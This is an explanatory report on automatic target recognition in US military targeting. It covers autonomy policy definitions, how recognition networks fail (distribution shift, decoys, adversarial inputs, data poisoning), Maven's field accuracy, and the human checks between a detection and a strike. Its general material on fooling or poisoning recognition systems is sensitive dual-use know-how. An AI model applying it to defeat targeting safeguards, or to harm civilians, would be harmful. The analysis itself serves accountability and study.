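# Human and machine decisions in military target recognition, and who has the authority to delegate them

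## Recognition systems, human roles and the chain of command

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and label objects or people of military interest in data from cameras, radars and other sensors. Armed forces use it to search more imagery than analysts could watch, and some weapons carry it on board. Military officials generally say that a person still decides whether to attack what the software has found. Commanders, defence officials, heads of government and legislators have the power to let the software's findings lead straight to a strike instead.

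Most of the vocabulary is American. The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, issued a policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), contains definitions that people now repeat in public debate, often inaccurately.

### Recognition, decision support and weapons

Given a frame of drone video, a recognition system might draw a rectangle around a vehicle, label it "tank" and score how well the image fits that label. This output does not settle whether attacking the vehicle would be lawful or sensible. An analyst or a machine can nominate the vehicle, meaning put it forward as a possible target, but someone must still approve the nomination.

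A decision-support system draws on a wider range of material. It combines nominations, intelligence reports, maps and the positions of friendly forces, then ranks the targets or recommends a weapon for each. The Pentagon's best-known example is the Maven Smart System. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine in June 2026, reports on a draft House of Representatives provision that offers a workable definition: AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force.

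The same recognition software can run on an analyst's server or aboard a drone that dives on whatever it recognises. Only the drone delivers force, and this matters legally because the Pentagon's directive covers only weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande object to this in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. They argue that software which picks targets and assigns drones to them makes the lethal choice, so it should count as a weapon system even if it runs only on a server. Their argument applies most strongly to systems that are not yet finished. In *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the department uses any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

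### The stages of targeting

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to a strike the kill chain. Armed forces divide it up differently, but six stages cover the ground.

| Stage | What happens | Who or what does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor picks up something that may matter | Software, routinely, alongside analysts |
| Identify | The object gets a label: truck, launcher, radar | Software for the type of object; people for most of what depends on context |
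| Track | The object stays in view as it moves | Software, routinely |
| Decide | Someone chooses whether to attack it | People, except in some defensive systems and a few other weapons |
| Strike | The weapon travels to the target and hits it | Often the weapon itself after launch |
| Assess | Analysts judge what the strike hit and whether to repeat it | Mostly people, with help from image-comparison software |

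Automation is thus common before and after the decision to strike, but rare in the decision itself. Bondar and Mande report, for example, that target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, but that one small attack drone still needs three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to strike. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the target groups on their screens. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article on the national security law forum Just Security, the drones could then correct their course after losing the radio signal, pick out targets by computer vision and detonate on impact.

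By the Pentagon's account, the early stages of American targeting are less automated than talk of "AI targeting" suggests. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told a conference in November 2026 that developing targets still relied less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other human-led work (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*). Michael had reason to play down AI's role, since the same conversation touched on a US strike that hit a girls' school in Iran, the planning of which had involved an AI targeting system.

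### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in the decision to strike. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot strike a target until a person has approved it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it. With a *human out of the loop*, the system selects and strikes targets without anyone approving the strike or being able to stop it in time. A supervisor who has a stop button but only two seconds to make sense of the screen is effectively out of the loop, because that is too little time to decide whether to intervene.

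The US directive classifies weapons in a similar way but uses its own terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that these categories depend on the operator's role in targeting and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is.

A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The primer classes this as having a human in the loop and gives "fire and forget" missiles as an example. The person who selects the target and launches the missile is in the loop, even without watching it until impact.

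An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which has existed for decades, fits this definition. According to Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022), the Harpy in its autonomous mode can circle over an area for up to nine hours, waiting for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars. When it detects a match, it homes in on the source and attacks.

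An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* also selects and engages targets by itself, but its operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. In automatic mode, for example, the Phalanx gun on US warships detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can order it to hold fire. The primer contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, as common speech does. In the directive's glossary, though, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, so US policy classes a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous.

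### Why the line runs through target selection

The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify possible targets on its own, alert an operator to them, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and home in at the end, provided that an operator decides which targets to engage. Autonomy in flight does not affect this classification. Allen gives the example of a Pentagon official who wanted hypersonic missiles to use AI to optimise their flight. This would not change the missiles' status under the directive, because they would still be going after targets that a person chose.

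The likely argument for putting the boundary at selection is that selection turns a general permission to fight into an attack on one vehicle and the people in it. The main questions in the law of war concern that attack: whether the object is military, who is near it, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Navigation decisions, such as steering around a hill, don't raise these questions.

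An operator may select a group as well as a single object. The glossary defines a specific target group as a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, so a model of tank does not qualify. An operator who selects a formation has evidence about those vehicles, including where they are and whose they are. An operator who sends a weapon to hit any T-72 (a Soviet-designed tank that many armies own) in a valley has only described a kind of object, and the weapon determines which objects there match it. If the weapon mistakes a captured tank in friendly hands for an enemy one, it strikes the tank without anyone having looked. The Harpy counts as autonomous for the same reason. Its library describes types of radar, and no operator has chosen the particular radar it hits.

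How long a selection remains valid is less clear. The Just Security article describes a hypothetical case in which a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for them one by one, they could be engaging the group that the commander selected or choosing new targets from a class. The directive does not specify which, and its text reasonably supports either reading.

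A weapon's category also cannot be determined from its hardware alone. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch and would hit any suitable object they found. They count as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will detect only the selected target when it switches on. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each engagement, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice. For other weapons, the facts are disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the weapon had acted autonomously. The manufacturer rejects that account.

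### Command, rules and authority

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass. In the United States it runs from the president to the secretary of defense, then to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region or a field such as special operations, and down through their subordinates to the crew that fires. Software cannot be part of this chain, because the chain consists of individuals. A commander who lets a machine choose targets remains answerable for that decision. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, a defence official likewise says that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool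 rests with the operator and the chain of command.

*Rules of engagement* are orders from higher authority that specify when, where and against whom troops may use force. They might forbid firing across a border or limit a unit to self-defence. They can be stricter than the law of war but not looser.

*Engagement authority* is the power to order an attack on a target. A named commander holds it and can often delegate it. A general might reserve approval of all strikes on city buildings but let a battalion commander approve strikes on vehicles in open country. Both officers follow the same rules about what they may attack, and engagement authority determines which of them decides.

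### Approving a weapon and authorising its use

The question of who let a machine decide can refer to either of two acts, which different people perform at different times.

One decision is whether to approve a type of weapon, which is separate from ordering an attack. Top Pentagon officials must review and approve certain autonomous weapons for US forces before development and again before fielding. They look at the design, the tests, the training and the law.

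A commander in an operation authorises the weapon's use, deciding whether to send it, over what area, for how long and in which mode. The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and combatant commanders to use each weapon in line with its testing and approval.

The approval therefore sets an upper limit on the autonomy a commander may use. Suppose the Pentagon has approved a drone to hunt radars without further human input. One commander may let it do so over an empty stretch of coast, while another, fighting near a city with a civilian airport, may require an operator to confirm every target. Neither needs new approval from Washington. But if a drone is approved only as a semi-autonomous weapon, a commander cannot switch it to choosing targets for attack without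 specific approval from the senior officials, except for a short list of exempt uses, mostly defensive.

### What US policy requires of people

Under the directive's central standard, a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The wording is deliberately vague. The primer quotes a 2018 US government paper, which says that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, kind of warfare or function. The primer adds that the policy calls for broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. Much of that involvement can take place before launch.

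Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control" instead. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025. It is meant to be the stricter standard, since "control" suggests control over the particular attack as well as the decision to send the weapon. But it has no agreed definition either, and governments do not always distinguish between the two phrases. Britain's defence ministry uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another.

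Neither phrase amounts to a human in the loop, and US policy does not require one, though many people, including senior officers, have believed it does. The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that work without one. Allen quotes an army colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who wrongly said in 2021 that existing policy required a person to authorise each engagement, and a four-star general who made much the same mistake about lethal force against people. The colonel's mistake also mattered in practice, because defensive systems of the sort his office dealt with can be exempt even from the senior review.

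The belief persists among senior officials. In June 2026 the defence official who spoke to NOTUS attributed to Directive 3000.09 the position that autonomous capabilities have always had a person in the loop. The directive contains no such statement. The official may have meant that a person always decides to switch the weapon on, but that is also true of the Harpy, so "in the loop" in that sense does not distinguish one kind of weapon from another.

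The claim is more plausible as a description of current practice. The Pentagon revised the military's targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not released it. According to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), the doctrine describes present systems as having a human in the loop. It also anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, and it acknowledges that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. The White House's June order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Under the 2023 text, which appears to be the latest public version, moving to such weapons would require approvals but no policy change.

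## How a machine identifies a target, and how it goes wrong

A commander who approves a target nomination and a drone that attacks without human approval both rely on software that has already labelled an object in the sensor data. If the label is wrong, everyone further along the kill chain works from that mistake and may have little reason to suspect it.

### From sensor data to a labelled object

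Older air-defence weapons such as Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, which engineers can trace after an accident. Most new recognition systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. According to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), designers cannot reliably predict how such a network will respond to conditions outside its training data. The report's publisher, Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions.

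To train a network, people first draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images and label them. The network labels the same images, and a training program compares its labels with the human ones and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the network can label new images, provided they resemble the training images. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, later produced the Maven Smart System. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. Images with no target also matter, because they help the network distinguish a launcher from a crane.

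Once in use, the system performs *detection*, which finds the parts of an image that may contain a target, and *classification*, which assigns each part to a category. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes these as separate stages in its survey of synthetic aperture radar. This radar builds images from reflected microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud. Many camera-based systems do both in one pass, which makes them fast enough for live video.

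Every detection carries a confidence score, often between 0 and 1. Operators can safely read a score of 0.9 as a nine-in-ten chance that the label is right only if engineers have checked the scores against real outcomes in similar conditions, because a network can give a high score to something quite unlike its training images. Engineers or operators choose a threshold, say 0.6, and the system displays only detections that score above it.

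Tracking software then links detections from one video frame to the next, so that a moving truck counts as the same truck throughout. A strike also requires the truck's position on the ground. In Maven's first deployment, a Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur converted on-screen positions into map coordinates, which analysts had previously done by hand, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017).

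Fusion compares the detection with other data, such as radar, intercepted radio signals or earlier photographs. US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The user sees a yellow box around a possible target, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the label. Fusion helps most when the sources fail in different ways. An inflatable launcher may look convincing on camera but show no engine heat in infrared. But if two reports come from the same mistaken informant, their agreement doesn't make the detection more likely to be correct.

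### Precision, recall and the threshold

A recognition system can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag something that is not a target, which is a false positive, or miss a real target, which is a false negative. Two measures capture them:

Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of the system's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real targets present that it detects. The false-positive rate is the share of *non-targets* that the system flags. When targets are rare, a system can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision.

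In a hypothetical example, sensors photograph 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The software flags 90% of the launchers (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles (its false-positive rate). That makes 90 launchers and 198 other vehicles. Only 90 of the 288 flagged vehicles are launchers, a precision of 31%.

Precision is low because launchers are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same software would flag 900 of them and 180 other vehicles, and its precision would be 83%. A single "accuracy" figure does not reveal this problem. In the original case, the software classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, or 97.9%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99% and find no launchers.

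Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. With invented but plausible rates for the same 10,000 vehicles, the trade might look like this:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 10% | 98 | 990 | 9% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 70 | about 20 | 78% |

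An analyst who has time to check each flag might choose the low setting. Even the high setting is poor for a weapon that strikes whatever it flags, because more than one strike in five would hit something other than a launcher and 30 launchers would escape. Only better sensors, better training or more evidence can improve both measures at once.

A human reviewer can provide further evidence. Suppose a reviewer looks at the 288 vehicles from the middle setting and accepts 95% of the true detections and 5% of the false ones. On average, that leaves 85.5 launchers and 9.9 other vehicles, and precision rises to about 90%. A hurried reviewer who accepts the same share of true detections but half of the false ones approves 85.5 launchers and 99 other vehicles, and precision rises only to about 46%. Because both reviewers approve the same number of launchers on average, a commander who counted only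 destroyed launchers could not tell which reviewer was more accurate.

The same calculation can be done in odds. The odds that a vehicle is a launcher start at 1 to 99. A flag from the software multiplies them by 45 (90% divided by 2%). The careful reviewer's approval multiplies them by a further 19, and the hurried reviewer's by 1.9. But multiplying the machine's factor by the reviewer's is valid only if their mistakes are independent. A person who studies the same blurred frame, with the machine's box already drawn on it, may make the same mistake for the same reason, and automation bias makes that more likely.

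### Accuracy in the field: Maven from 2017

Maven's first algorithms began analyzing wartime video from small ScanEagle drones in December 2017. Government Executive reported that they correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time in the first few days, and about 80% after six software updates in about eight days. The team had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unfamiliar animals.

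Manson's later reporting is less favourable to the software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after it began to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong. Early versions labelled clouds as flying school buses. These accounts are consistent with the official 80% if that figure was the share of real objects that the software named correctly, because such a measure ignores detections where there was no real object.

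A 2024 comparison found that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. Bloomberg reported these numbers, and other publications repeat them, including *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That article omits the number of images, the rate of false alarms, and whether the analysts had Maven's help. The comparison suggests that people were better at that task at that time, but it is weak evidence about the software of 2026.

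Maven models that had a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Engineers call this kind of difference between the training data and the data in use *distribution shift*. It happened again in 2022, when the algorithms were not prepared for Ukraine's snow and Russia's tanks. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the Americans gathered new satellite imagery, including pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight.

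Retraining helped but did not eliminate false alarms. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, searching an area 30 kilometres by 30 would produce 9,000 incorrect detections.

### The newest tests

Public tests from 2025 and 2026 find the same weakness in newer networks. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) uses MSTAR, a public American set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Researchers have measured radar recognition on MSTAR for more than 25 years, and modern networks now score about 99%. Shaya blanked out the centre of each image, including the vehicle, then trained and tested a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images share the same background, so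 a network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it.

That shortcut fails when the ground changes. Shaya also trained a network on a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, using only images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8% on held-back images from those scenes and 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya removed the background from the training and test images, the score on the new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background therefore caused some of the errors, but most of the drop has another cause. A larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored lower on the new scenes, at 16.8%.

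Accuracy also depends on the angle from which the radar looks down at the target. It averaged 57% when the closest training images came from an angle 15 degrees away, and 26% when the gap was 45 degrees. Shaya deliberately kept the training sets small and equal in size, so the decline is more informative than the absolute scores. An air force that has radar images of an enemy vehicle only from high overhead should expect less accurate recognition when its radar views the vehicle from near the horizon.

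Developers can fill such gaps by simulating the missing images. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images from two radar simulators and reached almost 88% on the real MSTAR images. This is below 99%, but the networks probably could not use the shortcut that Shaya found, since their training images did not come from MSTAR's fields. However, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) explains that a vehicle's radar signature depends on the sensor's frequency and noise and on the surroundings. A simulator that oversimplifies any of these brings back the distribution shift.

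*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detection models on camera footage from a European Defence Fund project. The footage showed people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks and self-propelled guns, in Norwegian snow and French rain, sometimes behind trees. The best model reached an average precision of 29.3%, a score that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. For small objects filmed from the air, no model reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure, which requires the predicted box to fit the object closely.

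The models behind those scores had learned from civilian images, so the test measures how well civilian training carries over to military scenes. A fielded system trained on military data should do better. Some of the errors that lowered the scores were harmless, as when a model's box enclosed a tank but left out the gun barrel. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved the results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground.

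None of these tests measured the current Maven software. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that interprets satellite imagery, took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has created formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them from Maven. The Royal Australian Air Force's professional development site summarises warnings from experts who doubt that the Pentagon has the staff or test facilities to verify such systems independently. Without published scores for particular terrain, sensors and types of target, outsiders cannot judge how well the current software performs.

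### Camouflage, decoys and misleading inputs

An enemy also tries to cause errors deliberately. Camouflage causes false negatives when a net or a stand of trees hides part of a target's outline and the score falls below the threshold. Decoys cause false positives, and they can be cheap. If the enemy in the illustrative example adds 500 dummy launchers, and the software flags 90% of them as it does the real ones, it produces 450 more false detections. Precision falls from 31% to 12%, although the software's error rates on everything else are unchanged.

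An *adversarial input* exploits the way a network processes images. Researchers have put tape on a stop sign in a particular pattern and made a recognition system label it, with high confidence, as a speed limit sign. A person would see a stop sign with tape on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites such cases to argue for keeping people involved, because they can spot manipulation that software misses. This argument is sound for tape on a sign but weaker for a good dummy tank, which can also fool a person. Road-sign experiments also don't show how often such patterns would work against a moving drone that views a vehicle from changing distances and angles.

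An adversary can also attack earlier, through *data poisoning*, which means tampering with the training images or their labels so that the network learns to classify, for instance, a certain civilian vehicle as military. Operators may not notice, because the software runs normally and its mistakes look like confident detections.

### Old reference data

Recognition systems compare what their sensors detect with records made earlier, which go out of date as armies modify their vehicles, add armour and buy new types. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) warns that models with fixed training sets risk quickly becoming obsolete for this reason. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, wants the agency and the military to retrain the models continuously.

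Updating the image library for only some vehicle types can reduce accuracy on the rest. Shaya tested a network that had training images from the current viewing angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. At a 45-degree gap in viewing angle, accuracy on the neglected types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images from the current angle. The network misidentified most pictures of the neglected vehicles as types it had images of from that angle. In the field, a network could easily mislabel a new or rarely photographed vehicle as a familiar one.

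The software may also correctly match a building to an entry in a target file that describes what the building was years ago. More accurate image recognition will not fix this, because the error is in the file. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, notes that intelligence on Iran may have been out of date, a possibility that bears on the strike on the girls' school in Minab.

### Where machines do better than people

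People also make recognition errors, especially on long shifts. In 2017 General John Shanahan, who oversaw Project Maven, said that analysts were staring at video for 6 to 11 hours at a time (AIwire, 2017). Labelling and sorting images by hand is tedious and leads to burnout and errors from fatigue, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Analysts never see much of the imagery. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Even imperfect software can find targets in images that nobody would otherwise see.

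Manson's book describes two cases in which software outperformed people. In one, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. In the other, during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

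Both are good evidence that software can catch what a tired or distracted person overlooks, and the shepherd case shows that this can protect civilians as well as find enemies. They are weaker evidence of overall reliability, because we don't know how many false alarms the screeners had to dismiss. A system with a very low threshold would also have found the man in the bushes, but it would have flagged many empty bushes too. The results from the Philippines make it hard to accept, as a general rule, what one member of the Maven team told Manson, that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

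Pierson argues more carefully that software should do the first pass by default, because it searches faster and more consistently, and that people should spend their time on interpretation. Pierson compares this with radiology, where software can mark possible tumours while doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. The earlier arithmetic supports this division of work if reviewers have enough time. A low threshold followed by a careful review can give both high recall and high precision, but it also gives reviewers far more false detections to reject.

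### Recognising an object and judging an attack

Recognition software identifies targets by their shape, heat, movement, and the strength of their radar echo. But whether an attack is lawful often depends on facts that have no fixed appearance, such as what people are using a vehicle for, whether its crew is surrendering, or how many civilians are behind a nearby wall. For example, a truck carrying shells can look the same from above as one carrying flour.

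Better recognition narrows this gap only a little. In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms had difficulty with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. An improved algorithm would correctly label such a wreck as a tank, but striking it would usually still be pointless. Finer categories do help. Pierson notes that telling a T-72 from a T-90, a newer Russian tank, can have legal consequences and affect the risk of escalation, whereas an intelligence analyst may only need to know that the object is a tank. The study by Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, cars and vans into a single class called "vehicle", so the models it tested could not even identify an object as a tank, and an operator would have had to judge the threat.

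The same display can include some legal information. Maven's map, for example, outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. It shows a school correctly only if someone has recorded the school and kept the record current. In the illustrative example, 90% precision means that nine in ten of the approved vehicles are launchers. A launcher parked beneath a block of flats counts as a success in that figure, whether or not attacking it would be lawful.

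Manson describes how American planners might accept much cruder recognition in a war in the western Pacific. On board drones, Maven's algorithms had recognised Chinese destroyers only some of the time. But commanders could declare a stretch of sea a combat zone, give merchant ships time to leave and treat whatever remained as hostile. The software would then only need to detect a vessel. In terms of the earlier example, this would raise the share of targets from 1% to nearly 100%, where even a poor system has high precision. This assumes that the civilians have left. If a fishing crew never received the warning, the software would correctly detect a vessel, and whoever declared the area clear would have made the fatal error.

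## What people do between a machine's suggestion and the decision to strike

Even when software labels an object correctly, people still have most of the decision to make. They have to find out who is near the object and what it is doing there, and judge whether attacking it would be worth the harm. In US operations, staff now do much of this work in the Maven Smart System, which also shows them the software's detections.

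### From video search to strike planning

Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data company, took its place and built the Maven Smart System. CSIS reports that before the platform existed, staff carried detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said in 2026 that people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

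The US military first said publicly in 2024 that Maven had helped find the targets for particular strikes, according to Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes.

In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, to Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that commanders can have Maven with Claude list targets of a given type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One (2026), however, reports that Claude helps coordinate Maven's other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Both accounts could be true if Claude handles the request and older software produces the list. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 has put Claude's future in Maven in doubt, but Maven's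 use keeps spreading. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that an agreement of October 1 lets every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, use it.

### One nomination, step by step

Current targeting doctrine is not public, so outsiders know the steps from demonstrations, older manuals and what officials tell journalists. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) lists the people who have traditionally taken part: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who match targets to weapons), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven is now used between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews.

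Suppose software analyzing drone video draws a box around a truck parked beside a bakery at the edge of a town and labels it a missile launcher. Staff may do the following checks in a different order, or several at once.

| Check | What the software does | What the person adds | Whom that person can consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Boxes and labels the truck | Accepts, corrects or rejects the label | Imagery specialists, the drone crew |
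| Corroboration | Gathers other reports about the same place | Judges how old the reports are and whether they share a source | The agencies that collected them |
| No-strike list | Outlines the protected sites on record | Looks for sites that nobody has recorded | Regional analysts, database managers |
| Civilian harm | Shows known civilian sites and populations | Estimates who will be there at the time of the strike | Civilian-harm specialists |
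| Weapon | Ranks the aircraft and weapons available | Chooses a weapon and a time that limit the harm | Weapons specialists, aircrew |
| Legal advice | Assembles the file that the lawyer reads | Applies the law and the rules of engagement | More senior lawyers |
| Approval | Presents the options and transmits the order | Approves, delays or refuses | The whole staff, higher command |

An analyst checks the software's label by comparing the box it drew with the video, and can ask the drone crew for a second pass from another angle. The software's confidence score is a poor substitute for that second look. Military Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting system that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, with a confidence score of 90%. The same article cites Pentagon figures published in 2024 that put Maven's accuracy below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

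Fixed targets, such as a headquarters or barracks, usually come from a list that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has built up over decades. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that military lawyers scrutinise this list and that reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

To corroborate a machine's suggestion, an analyst can use Maven to bring up a radio intercept and last week's satellite photograph of the same yard. The analyst still has to check where each item came from, which is harder when software wrote part of the file. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 after a report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst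 had given a chatbot intercepts and details from the ship's manifest, and it misidentified the cargo, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the boarding.

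That report looked like a standard document, and a reader had no obvious reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from (*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026). She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

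Under US doctrine, target vetting, a formal check on the underlying intelligence, is optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting, adds that the main target database dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual entry and is not connected to at least two other intelligence databases. An analyst who phones a colleague may therefore learn something that no search in Maven would find.

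The **no-strike list** records places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals and schools. The bakery is probably not on it, but that does not make it a lawful target, and the people queuing outside have legal protection wherever they are.

In February 2026 US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, that a military database still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir then made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the software can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The software still cannot correct the authoritative database. An analyst who spots playground markings in a photograph has to get the people who run the database to change the entry, or the next planner will work from the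 same wrong entry.

A simple estimate of civilian deaths multiplies the number of civilians inside the weapon's danger area by the chance that each will die. In an invented example, 12 people are near a bakery at noon and each has a 25% chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 3. At three in the morning, with 2 people there, it is 0.5. But if families who fled fighting elsewhere are sleeping in its storeroom, bringing the total in the danger area to 30, it is 7.5. Software can do the multiplication instantly, but finding out how many people are there is harder and may take hours of watching or a call to someone who knows the town.

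Under a strategy launched in 2022, the Pentagon built up specialist teams that mapped the civilian surroundings, assessed who was likely to be present and proposed less dangerous ways to strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Pentagon cut the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. The teams' review had become routine but was never mandatory. NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 contains new material on civilian harm, but planners now have far fewer specialists to consult.

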